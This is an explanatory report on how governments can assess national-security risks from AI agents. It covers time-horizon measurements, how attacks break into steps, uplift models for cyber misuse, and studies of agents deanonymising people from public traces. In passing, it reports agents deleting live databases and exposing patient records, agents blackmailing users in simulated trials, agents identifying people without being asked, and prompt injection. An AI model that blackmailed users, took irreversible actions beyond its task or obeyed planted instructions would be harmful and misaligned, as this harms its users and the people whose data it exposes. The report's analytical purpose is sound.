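# Agentic AI and national security: how to assess the risks that delegated, multi-step AI systems pose to governments

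## What AI agents are and what a government threat assessment must decide

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step itself. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tools let it search the web, read files, run code, send email or operate other software. Governments study agents as a security matter because an agent that can do a day of office work may also help someone break into a network or research a weapon, and because an agent can cause damage nobody intended. They usually do so through a threat assessment, a reasoned judgement of who could cause which harm, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

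A chatbot can recommend shares, but an agent with access to a brokerage account can buy them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of agent tools from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes agents by this ability to change things outside the conversation. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) distinguishes them by initiative, because earlier systems react to prompts while agents are proactive. It also notes that no definition is universally accepted and that agency is a matter of degree, increasing with the complexity of the goal and environment and with the system's independence and adaptability. The word "proactive" can mislead, because in today's systems people still set the broad goal and the agent works out how to reach it.

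### The working loop

Suppose an official at a transport ministry gives an agent the goal of writing a report on container traffic at four ports over the past five years. The agent's model first writes a plan: find each port authority's statistics, extract the yearly totals, put them in one table, and draft the text. It then produces a tool call, which is a short structured instruction, to search for the first port's figures. The model cannot run the search itself, so a surrounding program, called a scaffold, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

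The result shows that this port publishes its figures in tonnes, while the plan was based on numbers of containers. So the model adds a step to the plan to look for a common unit and issues another call. It opens a spreadsheet, runs code to add up monthly figures, finds a year missing and searches for a press release that might fill the gap. The loop of plan, call, result and revised plan continues until the model marks the report as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

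The agent looked for a common unit without being told to. In older automation, a programmer writes each step in advance, and an unexpected unit would have stopped the program. An agent can keep going, but if it converts tonnes to containers with a poor rule of thumb early on, every later table will contain the error, and the official will see only a tidy report. Long tasks are also difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. According to Stein, how complex a goal an agent can handle depends on the size of that window, a memory system that carries notes from one window to the next, and the model's skill at choosing steps.

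Delegation means giving an agent a goal and leaving it to choose and carry out the steps, as the official did. The official used a research agent, which searches, reads and combines many sources to answer a question or write a report. OpenAI's deep research is a commercial example. A browsing agent operates websites as a person would, filling in forms and clicking buttons. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent added this ability to research. If one port kept its statistics behind a query form, a browsing agent could fill it in. Because a browsing agent could also take actions such as booking a berth, it raises different worries from a research agent.

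### The properties that matter for security

An agent can act only through the tools it has access to. Stein sorts tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something, from editing a file to steering a drone). An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot move money itself. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting models to tools. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Stein inferred use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone ran the tools, so the direction of the trend is more certain than the percentages. Wider tool access also exposes an agent to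 more prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message to make an agent that reads them disobey its user.

Agents are also persistent. People tend to give up after checking two hundred dull records or failing at the same step nine times, but an agent will continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A government or gang must recruit and train each skilled worker, but it can start another copy of an agent immediately.

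The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports company figures showing that, in October 2026, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that cost, a well-funded state can afford to run more agents than a lone criminal can.

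A researcher who spent a whole workday supervising 5.7 workdays of agent activity could give each agent-hour about ten and a half minutes. In practice, the attention each action gets must be much lower. It depends partly on settings, since users can configure a coding agent to ask before each risky step or to carry out a long series of such steps from one prompt. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can surface in thousands of places at once, which rarely happens with human error.

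### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. A standard way to write such a curve is

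p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the expert's time, h the 50% horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. The horizon measures difficulty, and has nothing to do with how many hours the agent runs.

By November 2026 the horizon had reached about one human work week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes them from press coverage of METR's latest update. The full title of the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In May METR had considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its old set of tasks. The new set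 includes much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for that set are estimates.

Agents succeed much less often on work that people actually delegate. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%, though part of the increase may reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Taken at face value, the October figures imply that agents complete about half of delegated research tasks that would take a person around two to four hours or a little less, which is a tenth or less of a forty-hour week.

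Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of task. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and METR compares them to work for a new hire or freelancer with little context. When the update asked models to design evaluations for METR's own use, staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Results vary widely even within OpenAI, where agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*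 (2026).

An assessor therefore has to ask which kind of task a given harm resembles. Agents are suited to tasks with immediate feedback, such as testing whether a stolen password works, whereas someone planning a covert purchase may wait months to learn whether the plan was sound. The number of attempts also matters. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded at roughly a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only with that last group. An actor who gets a single try needs high reliability, and horizons are shorter at that standard. Faisal cites calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam that put the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

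Equal multiples of the time horizon do not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the measure for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so a forecast that simply extends the early doublings is poorly supported.

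### The parts of a threat assessment

Analysts commonly break a threat into actor, intent, capability, opportunity and consequence. In the ports example, a criminal group might lock up the booking systems for ransom. The group is the actor, and its intent is to make money. Its capability is the skills, staff, tools and funds it can use. Opportunity is a weakness in the target, such as an unrepaired flaw in software that can be reached from the internet. The consequence could range from a lost afternoon to weeks without fuel or medicine, depending on what the ports handle and how quickly their staff can switch to paper.

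If any of the first four is missing, the attack does not happen. A test of an AI model measures almost nothing but capability, so a high score is not enough to establish a threat. A group that already has the skills may still be a threat even if the model scores low. Agents may also increase opportunity, because many copies can search many targets for openings. They do little to change what people want, but by making an attempt easier they can draw in people who already wanted to attack and never thought it worth the effort.

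The scheme fits badly when an agent does harm that nobody asked for, because there is no hostile actor whose intent can be assessed. Instead of intent, the assessor has to consider how often, and in what circumstances, the model takes harmful steps outside its task.

### Who makes the assessments

Intelligence agencies know most about actors and their intent, but they cannot publish their sources. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, are strongest on opportunity and consequence because they see attacks and the state of defences. Governments have created specialist bodies to measure what AI models can do, because neither kind of agency was set up for that.

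Britain set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It tests leading models before and after release and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how it assesses cyber threats. Staff and security partners first identify scenarios that could cause serious harm, then define the abilities a model would need to make them possible and build tests for those abilities. The institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests when it wrote the agenda. Because such tests often underestimate what a model can do, specialists in AI and cybersecurity also work with the model directly and try to find how little human help an agent needs to finish a task.

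The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It evaluates commercial models, including foreign ones, for national security risks and is the industry's main contact in the US government for such testing.

Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A developer sees its model months before outsiders do and holds the records of how people use it. But it also wants to sell the model, which is one reason to value outside evaluators. METR has piloted risk assessments with five large developers, works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These bodies have no common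 standard, so two competent teams can examine the same model and reach different conclusions. As late as November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive cyber abilities of generative AI (*AI and Cybersecurity*, 2026, drawing on a meeting of experts).

### What an assessor must answer about an agent

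A threat assessment must decide which harmful tasks an agent makes easier. "Cyberattack" is too broad to test because it covers tasks that require different skills. For example, an agent may be good at writing a convincing false invoice but useless at taking control of a port's cranes.

A threat assessment must decide which actors an agent would help. Help that a state's own specialists would find trivial could greatly improve a novice's chances of success. In other cases, an agent gives good results only to someone expert enough to direct it and catch its errors. The AI Security Institute therefore studies how much expertise an actor needs to draw a given ability out of a model.

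Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise use. For crime, the institute compares it with what people can already do using the internet, including its hidden parts. If 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 15% with an agent, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. That means about 50 more successes if a thousand people try, but most likely one or none if only ten do. The same test result can therefore support an alarming assessment or a calm one, depending on an estimate of how many people want to do the task, which tests of the model can't provide.

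Finally, an assessor must consider what the agent might do unasked. Stein cites agents in ordinary commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and simulated trials in which agents blackmailed their users. The database and patient-record cases were mistakes that required no attacker, but they were possible only because the agents had tools capable of irreversible actions. An assessor therefore has to examine the permissions an organisation gives its agents as closely as the underlying model.

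## Break a threat into steps and find which barriers an agent lowers

To find out which parts of an attack an agent makes easier, assessors list the steps between the intention and the harm, then ask what stops an attacker at each one. These barriers can be a lack of knowledge, skill, labour, money, materials or secrecy. An agent may remove a barrier, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

For cyberattacks, assessors can start from existing lists. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, sorts them under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological or nuclear threats. For these, assessors have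 to build the list with specialists, and a forgotten step will make an attack look easier to carry out than it is.

Here is a rough version for the criminal group that wants to lock a port's booking system for ransom:

| Step | Main barrier | Likely effect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and study a target | Labour | Cheapens it, because one agent can read public material on many firms |
| Get into the network | Skill, labour | Cheapens it through better deceptive messages and faster use of known flaws |
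| Reach the booking system | Skill | Cheapens it, and may remove the barrier for some novices |
| Lock the data | Tools | Changes little, because criminals already sell such tools |
| Collect and hide the payment | Secrecy, contacts | Leaves it mostly alone |

The first three rows follow *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026), which argues that agents reduce the time, skill and cost of moving through an attack, although advanced attacks still depend on access and the operator's judgement. The last two rows are guesses that an assessor should check with police investigators.

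The next job is to find the steps that hold attackers back most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. Its researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attacks, including phishing and ransomware. They then used records of past breaches and interviews with experts to estimate how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes, and picked tests for the demanding stages. They argue that the main danger is AI making those stages easy. They propose tracking the resources needed for a fixed "basket" of attacks over time, much as statisticians track inflation.

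The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, but its pattern of scores is still instructive. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. Most published tests at the time focused on exploitation, so they would have missed the stage where the model was strongest.

### Help for novices and help for experts

An agent can help unskilled people do what experts already can. It can also let experts do more, work faster or attempt something new. Rodriguez and colleagues call the first effect "capability uplift" and gains in speed and scale "throughput uplift".

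Helping novices succeed and helping experts attack more often can produce very different amounts of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand novices each try an attack once a year and an agent raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Successful attacks rise from one a year to ten. Now suppose that 20 expert groups each make five attempts a year and succeed 30% of the time. If agents let each group make 50 attempts at the same success rate, successful attacks rise from 30 a year to 300. Both increases are tenfold, but the experts' 270 additional attacks do far more damage than the novices' nine. For a rare catastrophic attack, the novices might matter more, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to carry it out.

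The effects also need different tests. A trial with students can show what novices gain, while an expert's gain is better measured in hours saved or in targets they couldn't reach before. Developers' capability thresholds mix the two effects. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, while part of the AI company Magic's threshold is a tenfold fall in an expert's costs. Other thresholds don't specify the user's skill level, so a developer could test with novices and miss what an expert would gain.

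In practice, novices can also benefit from what experts gain. Koch expects few petty criminals to become elite hackers, but thinks many will rent services that package elite hackers' work.

### Multiplying the steps

If an attack needs every one of n steps to work, its chance of success is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. All the numbers in the next table are illustrative. The agent raises the chance of success at ordinary steps from 0.8 to 0.95, and the physical step, which the agent cannot help with, stays at 0.05.

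| Chain | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary steps | 11% | 60% |
| Nine ordinary steps and one physical step | 0.7% | 3% |
| The same chain with the physical step, at least one success in 20 independent attempts | 13% | 47% |

Small improvements at every step of the first chain add up to a large one. In the second chain, the physical step is a bottleneck, because the attack would succeed only 5% of the time even if the agent made every other step certain. Hands-on laboratory skill may be a similar bottleneck in biological attacks.

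The agent makes the first attack about 5.6 times as likely to succeed and the second about 4.7 times, so reporting only the relative increase would make the two threats look alike. The bottleneck is the step to test first, because raising its probability of success from 0.05 to 0.10 would double the attack's chance of success, whereas perfecting any other step, now at 0.95, would increase that chance by about a twentieth.

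The last row uses the formula 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts. An attack that works 3% of the time is a poor plan for someone who gets one try but a good one for someone who gets twenty. Agents can increase k as well as P, because each attempt takes fewer resources. With a hundred attempts, the 47% would become 96%. Criminals who send fraudulent messages can easily make that many attempts, but people who need months and scarce materials for each one cannot.

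### Where the simple model goes wrong

The product is exact when each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own version of the calculation. If an assessor instead measures each step separately and multiplies the averages, the result is too low, because an attacker who is good at one step tends to be good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers complete each of ten steps with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65. Multiplying the average of 0.8 across ten steps gives 11%. But the skilled half succeed 60% of the time and the others 1%, so the true figure is about 31%. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be related in the same way, since an AI model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably useful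 for hiding it too. Correcting for this is laborious, because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose the physical step is impossible for 95% of groups, however often they try, and always works for the other 5%. Twenty attempts then give a 4.7% chance of success without the agent and 5.0% with it, so nearly all the apparent uplift disappears. In METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, about a third of the tasks failed every time, which suggests that AI agents often fail in ways that retrying doesn't fix. An assessor should therefore ask why an attempt would fail before assuming that more attempts would improve an attacker's chances.

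Attackers also change route. A group that cannot trick an employee may look for a flaw in the port's software. If the two routes work with probabilities a and b, independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). A second route can make the hardest step much easier to complete. If the group with a 5% chance of completing the physical step also has a 20% chance of hiring someone who can already do it, its chance of completing that step rises to 24%, and the attack's overall chance of success with the agent goes from 3% to 15%. An assessor who lists only the most familiar route will underestimate the threat.

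Failed attempts can expose the attacker. If each failure carries a 10% chance of ending the campaign, for example through an arrest, twenty attempts with the agent give a 23% chance of success instead of 47%. Failure can also make the method less effective. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) observes that a cyber weapon works well only until defenders learn of it and repair the systems it exploits.

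Defenders have agents too, and if they halve the attacker's chance of success at any one step, they halve the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained an attacking agent on a simulated network, then trained a defending agent against it, and kept alternating between the two. After retraining, each side could adapt to the other's improvements, so an estimate that holds either side's abilities fixed is doubtful. The experiment provides little evidence about a small port authority with no security staff, and Oesch and colleagues expect organisations that can't afford to update their defences to fall behind. An assessor can at least go through the same list of steps twice, as *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) does, asking first what AI adds to the attack and then what it adds to the defence.

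### Published models of AI misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, produced one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on these steps. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimated yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

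The team calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, with the steps taken from the MITRE catalogue. They first used incident data and expert review to estimate each number for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system with given scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

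With the best AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the estimators expected more attempts to attract more police attention. In the espionage scenario, estimated damage fell. The team thought this was partly because AI tools of the time might hinder expert operators. It also attributed the fall partly to the language model that supplied the estimates, which tended to give narrower ranges than the original data supported, and this is a reason to ignore the espionage result.

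The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the study's capability levels are also out of date. The highest level was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both tests. Anterola and colleagues report that the best Cybench score had reached about 93% by July 2026, so AI has nearly reached that level on that test.

Anterola and colleagues use a coarser formula that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage, then adjusts for how widely a developer releases the model. Starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, they calculate that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. That implies public release would add roughly $67 billion a year in damage. They acknowledge that they chose most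 of the inputs themselves, and the $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. The calculation is most useful for showing how much the risk from the same model can vary with who has access to it. When they tried the method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

Another approach, used in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), is to estimate how long a novice would need to cause a given harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. If one would-be attacker in a thousand would work for a year and one in a hundred would work for two months, an assistant that cuts the job from a year to two months produces ten times as many serious attempts. Unlike a list of step probabilities, this method accounts for people who never start because the work would take too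 long. Its weak point is the willingness figure, since hardly anyone has data on it.

The threshold paper by Jackson and colleagues proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the estimates for the rest. If a new test showed that a model writes better phishing messages, the estimated risk of a break-in would rise automatically. Murray's team also uses such a network, but mainly to multiply the estimates for each step of one attack at a time. Jackson's team wants to model the wider system, including defences, and to trigger action when the probability of serious harm crosses a set level. This makes the model more complex, since a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others like it needs 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

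Murray's approach seems better for deciding which step to defend, and Jackson's for deciding whether a limit has been passed. Nobody can yet say which is more accurate. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes modelled here have not happened. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues recommends running several models and comparing them. If their dollar estimates of the damage differ but the same defence prevents the most damage in each, a government can still act on that result.

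### When to ask experts

All these models depend on expert judgement somewhere. Such judgement helps when nobody can run the relevant experiment but specialists have seen something close to it. No government will lend its best hackers to a controlled trial, for example, but people who have investigated state intrusions know where such operations tend to fail. Experts are less useful for judging AI abilities that nobody has observed. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage as the hypothetical AI got stronger.

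That study also shows how hard these estimates are to produce. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them in a workshop, then estimated again. Even so, one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another gave a figure three times lower than the starting value for a world without AI. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so the experts covered only ransomware attacks on small firms.

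Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-playing five invented experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. This is somewhat circular, because the estimates concern the danger of language models. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the total uplift from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Good agreement on individual steps is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the total.

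Before recruiting experts, an assessor can vary each uncertain number across its plausible range and see how much the result changes. The experts should then work on the few numbers that could change the decision.

### Choosing the comparison

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers measure uplift against different baselines, including their competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model among the possible baselines. Most evaluations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, still don't compare the models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

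A search engine is a sensible comparison for novices. Both groups should have the same time, pay, training and ordinary software, so that the agent is the only difference. The assessor also has to decide whether to switch off the AI-written answers that search engines now show.

An older model is the right comparison for measuring only what one more release would add, which may be very little if people can already download something equally capable. But using only this comparison can hide how the risk adds up. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with a search engine, and each new model raises the previous rate by a fifth. No single release looks alarming, but after four the rate has passed 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this drift, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery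 slope, particularly for open-weight models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A state or a rich criminal gang can realistically hire an expert, so it gains little from an agent that is only better than a search engine, but a lot from one that does the expert's work at a tenth of the price. Meta's published threshold similarly depends on whether AI can automate an attack for much less than the same service costs on the black market.

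A government will usually want two of these comparisons. A fixed comparison with no AI shows how far the total risk has risen, and a comparison with the best tool already available to the actor shows what a particular release changes. The government should also ask for the increase in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The fixed comparison will get harder to maintain as attackers adopt AI and records of attacks without it become scarce. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect that assessors may eventually have to recruit people to work without AI to measure the baseline.

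## Assess what research agents can uncover from public information

In the ransomware example, studying the target took less effort with an agent because most of that work is reading. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know who looks after the booking system at a port. A research agent searches for the port's name and finds a job advert that mentions the software. It searches for the software and the port together and finds a conference programme with a speaker's name. It then searches for that name and finds a professional profile, a running club's results and a relative's holiday photographs. It compares towns, ages and dates to decide whether the runner and the speaker are the same person, and drops the records that conflict. Finally, it writes a one-page summary of the employee's job, habits and family.

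The summary in this example would help someone bribe, threaten or deceive the employee, even though nobody published a secret. For the report *Information Environment* (2025), investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked for similar material about the US military. They found online forums with tracking data for an aircraft carrier, support groups where sailors' relatives shared photos and messages, and a private group where the ship's public affairs team posted promotions and squadron details. Anyone who combined this material with the navy's press releases about port visits could project the ship's route. In another case, investigators used a press release about a service member who had finished sniper training to find the person's date of birth and family photos. GAO invented its attack scenarios, but defence officials called them realistic and said they had seen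 people target family members during deployments.

### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. The separate items must not already reveal that association, and it must meet the normal standards for classification. Among other things, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosing it could do to national security. For example, repair dates, spare-parts orders and crew leave might each be harmless, but together they could show when a fleet can't sail.

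The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If an outsider's agent combines the same facts from the public web, the government can't classify the result and can only avoid publishing more information that would add to it.

The rule could also apply to what a government's own agents produce. If an official asks a research agent to summarise open sources, the summary is information produced for the government, and it might qualify for classification even though everything the agent read was public. If the agent runs on an ordinary commercial service, the official could create classified information on a company's computers.

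An experiment in the 1960s showed how much capable people could work out from public information. In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment. It paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified information. They had basic computing and technical support, and finished in April 1967 after three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible, although the declassified summary is heavily redacted.

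A design is far from a bomb, which also requires scarce material and people who can build it. But secrecy had not protected the design. The remaining barrier to producing it was the time of three trained people, and agents reduce the time such work takes. Separate tests are needed to determine whether they do so for biological weapons, where much of the literature is also public.

### How often agents identify the right person

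Deanonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous text or account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. About 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

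People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles are easier to identify than most. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52%. They also tested the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research and probably got two wrong, though nobody could confirm the matches for certain.

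In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) worked around the missing answers by generating 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves in question-and-answer threads on Reddit. They tested 15 configurations of AI models, most with web search. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees, taking between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. Two of the five used open-weight models, so providers can't prevent all such identification by blocking requests.

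Wen and Li also ran a smaller model on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The weaker model probably explains part of the gap, and some correct matches may have been impossible to verify. But the people behind the artificial interviews also had unusually large public footprints. Neither 48% nor 3.4% is a good estimate for civil servants, whose exposure probably varies a lot with their job and age.

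Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of sources that shared a few clues about one person. Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases when given a harmless task that did not ask it to identify anyone. A health ministry that asks an agent to analyse "anonymous" survey answers could therefore end up with respondents' names in its files.

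The same team repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings and a pool of 1,000 users, GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a matching program that experts had designed for this attack. Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model. With eight ratings, all the methods were right at least 97% of the time. Here, the agents mainly made the attack available to people who can't write the matching program.

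### Why rare targets produce false matches

Most of these tests guarantee that the right answer exists. A spy agency looking for intelligence officers among a forum's users has no such guarantee. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of an agent's matches that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool the agent searches. For those accounts, T is the rate of correct matches and F is the rate of wrong ones. N is how often the agent names someone when the owner isn't in the pool.

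Suppose T is 50%, F is 2% and N is 5%. If every owner is in the pool, 96% of matches are correct. If only one owner in a hundred is in the pool, about 9% of matches are correct, so the spy agency gets roughly ten wrong names for every right one.

An agent can avoid this by answering only when its confidence is very high. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method would find at least 9% of the findable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require a false-match rate of about one in a million. They tested 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a rate, so the 9% figure is best read as a conjecture.

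Profiling a named official largely avoids the problem, because the agent already knows who the person is and only has to collect facts about them. The agent can still confuse two people with the same name, but the official's employer, town and career usually help to tell them apart.

The evidence on this kind of profiling is thinner. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Heiding and colleagues, whose agents gathered public information and built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. The agents then wrote spear-phishing emails (deceptive messages tailored to one recipient), and people clicked the links about as often as they clicked links in emails written by human experts. Attackers also do this kind of reconnaissance before many network intrusions.

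### What it costs to profile 1,000 people

The following illustrative comparison uses the top of Lermen and colleagues' cost range and their Hacker News success rate. The other inputs are assumptions: an analyst costs $60 an hour, needs four hours to identify one person, succeeds as often as the agent, needs half an hour to check a match, and catches every error.

| | Analysts | Agents, with every match checked | Agents, with no checks |
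|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | $240,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Checking 743 matches | Included | $22,290 | $0 |
| Total | $240,000 | $26,290 | $4,000 |
| Correct identifications | 669 | 669 | 669 |
| Wrong names left in | 0 | 74 found and removed | 74 |
| Cost per correct identification | $359 | $39 | $6 |

Checking makes up 85% of the cost in the middle column. Agents are about nine times cheaper than analysts when checking is included and 60 times cheaper when it is left out. If checking a match took as long as finding one, the total cost of using agents would rise to about $182,000 and the saving would shrink to 24%. An assessor should therefore put more effort into estimating the checking time than into estimating the price of the model.

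Actors also differ in how much checking they need. A fraudster who emails all 743 people wastes 74 emails, which hardly matters. A service planning to recruit or arrest someone has to check carefully, which may take days per person.

GAO cites Duke University researchers who bought personal data on US service members from data brokers for as little as 12.5 cents a person. At that price, records on 1,000 people would cost $125. An agent could then match those records with what it finds on the web.

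### Was the information always available?

Sceptics can fairly say that agents reveal nothing a good investigator couldn't have found, and Lermen and colleagues largely agree. They think the models use the same clues as a skilled person, but at lower cost. The lower cost exposes more people. When each profile took hours, an intelligence service had to save its effort for ministers and generals. When a profile costs a few dollars, the service can also target a port's junior technicians, who may have access to more useful systems and have probably had less security training.

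This reply is weaker for some actors, such as a large intelligence service, which gains little from an agent when profiling a particular person because it could already profile anyone it cared about. The uplift also hasn't been measured well, since Lermen and colleagues only estimate that the work would take a human investigator hours.

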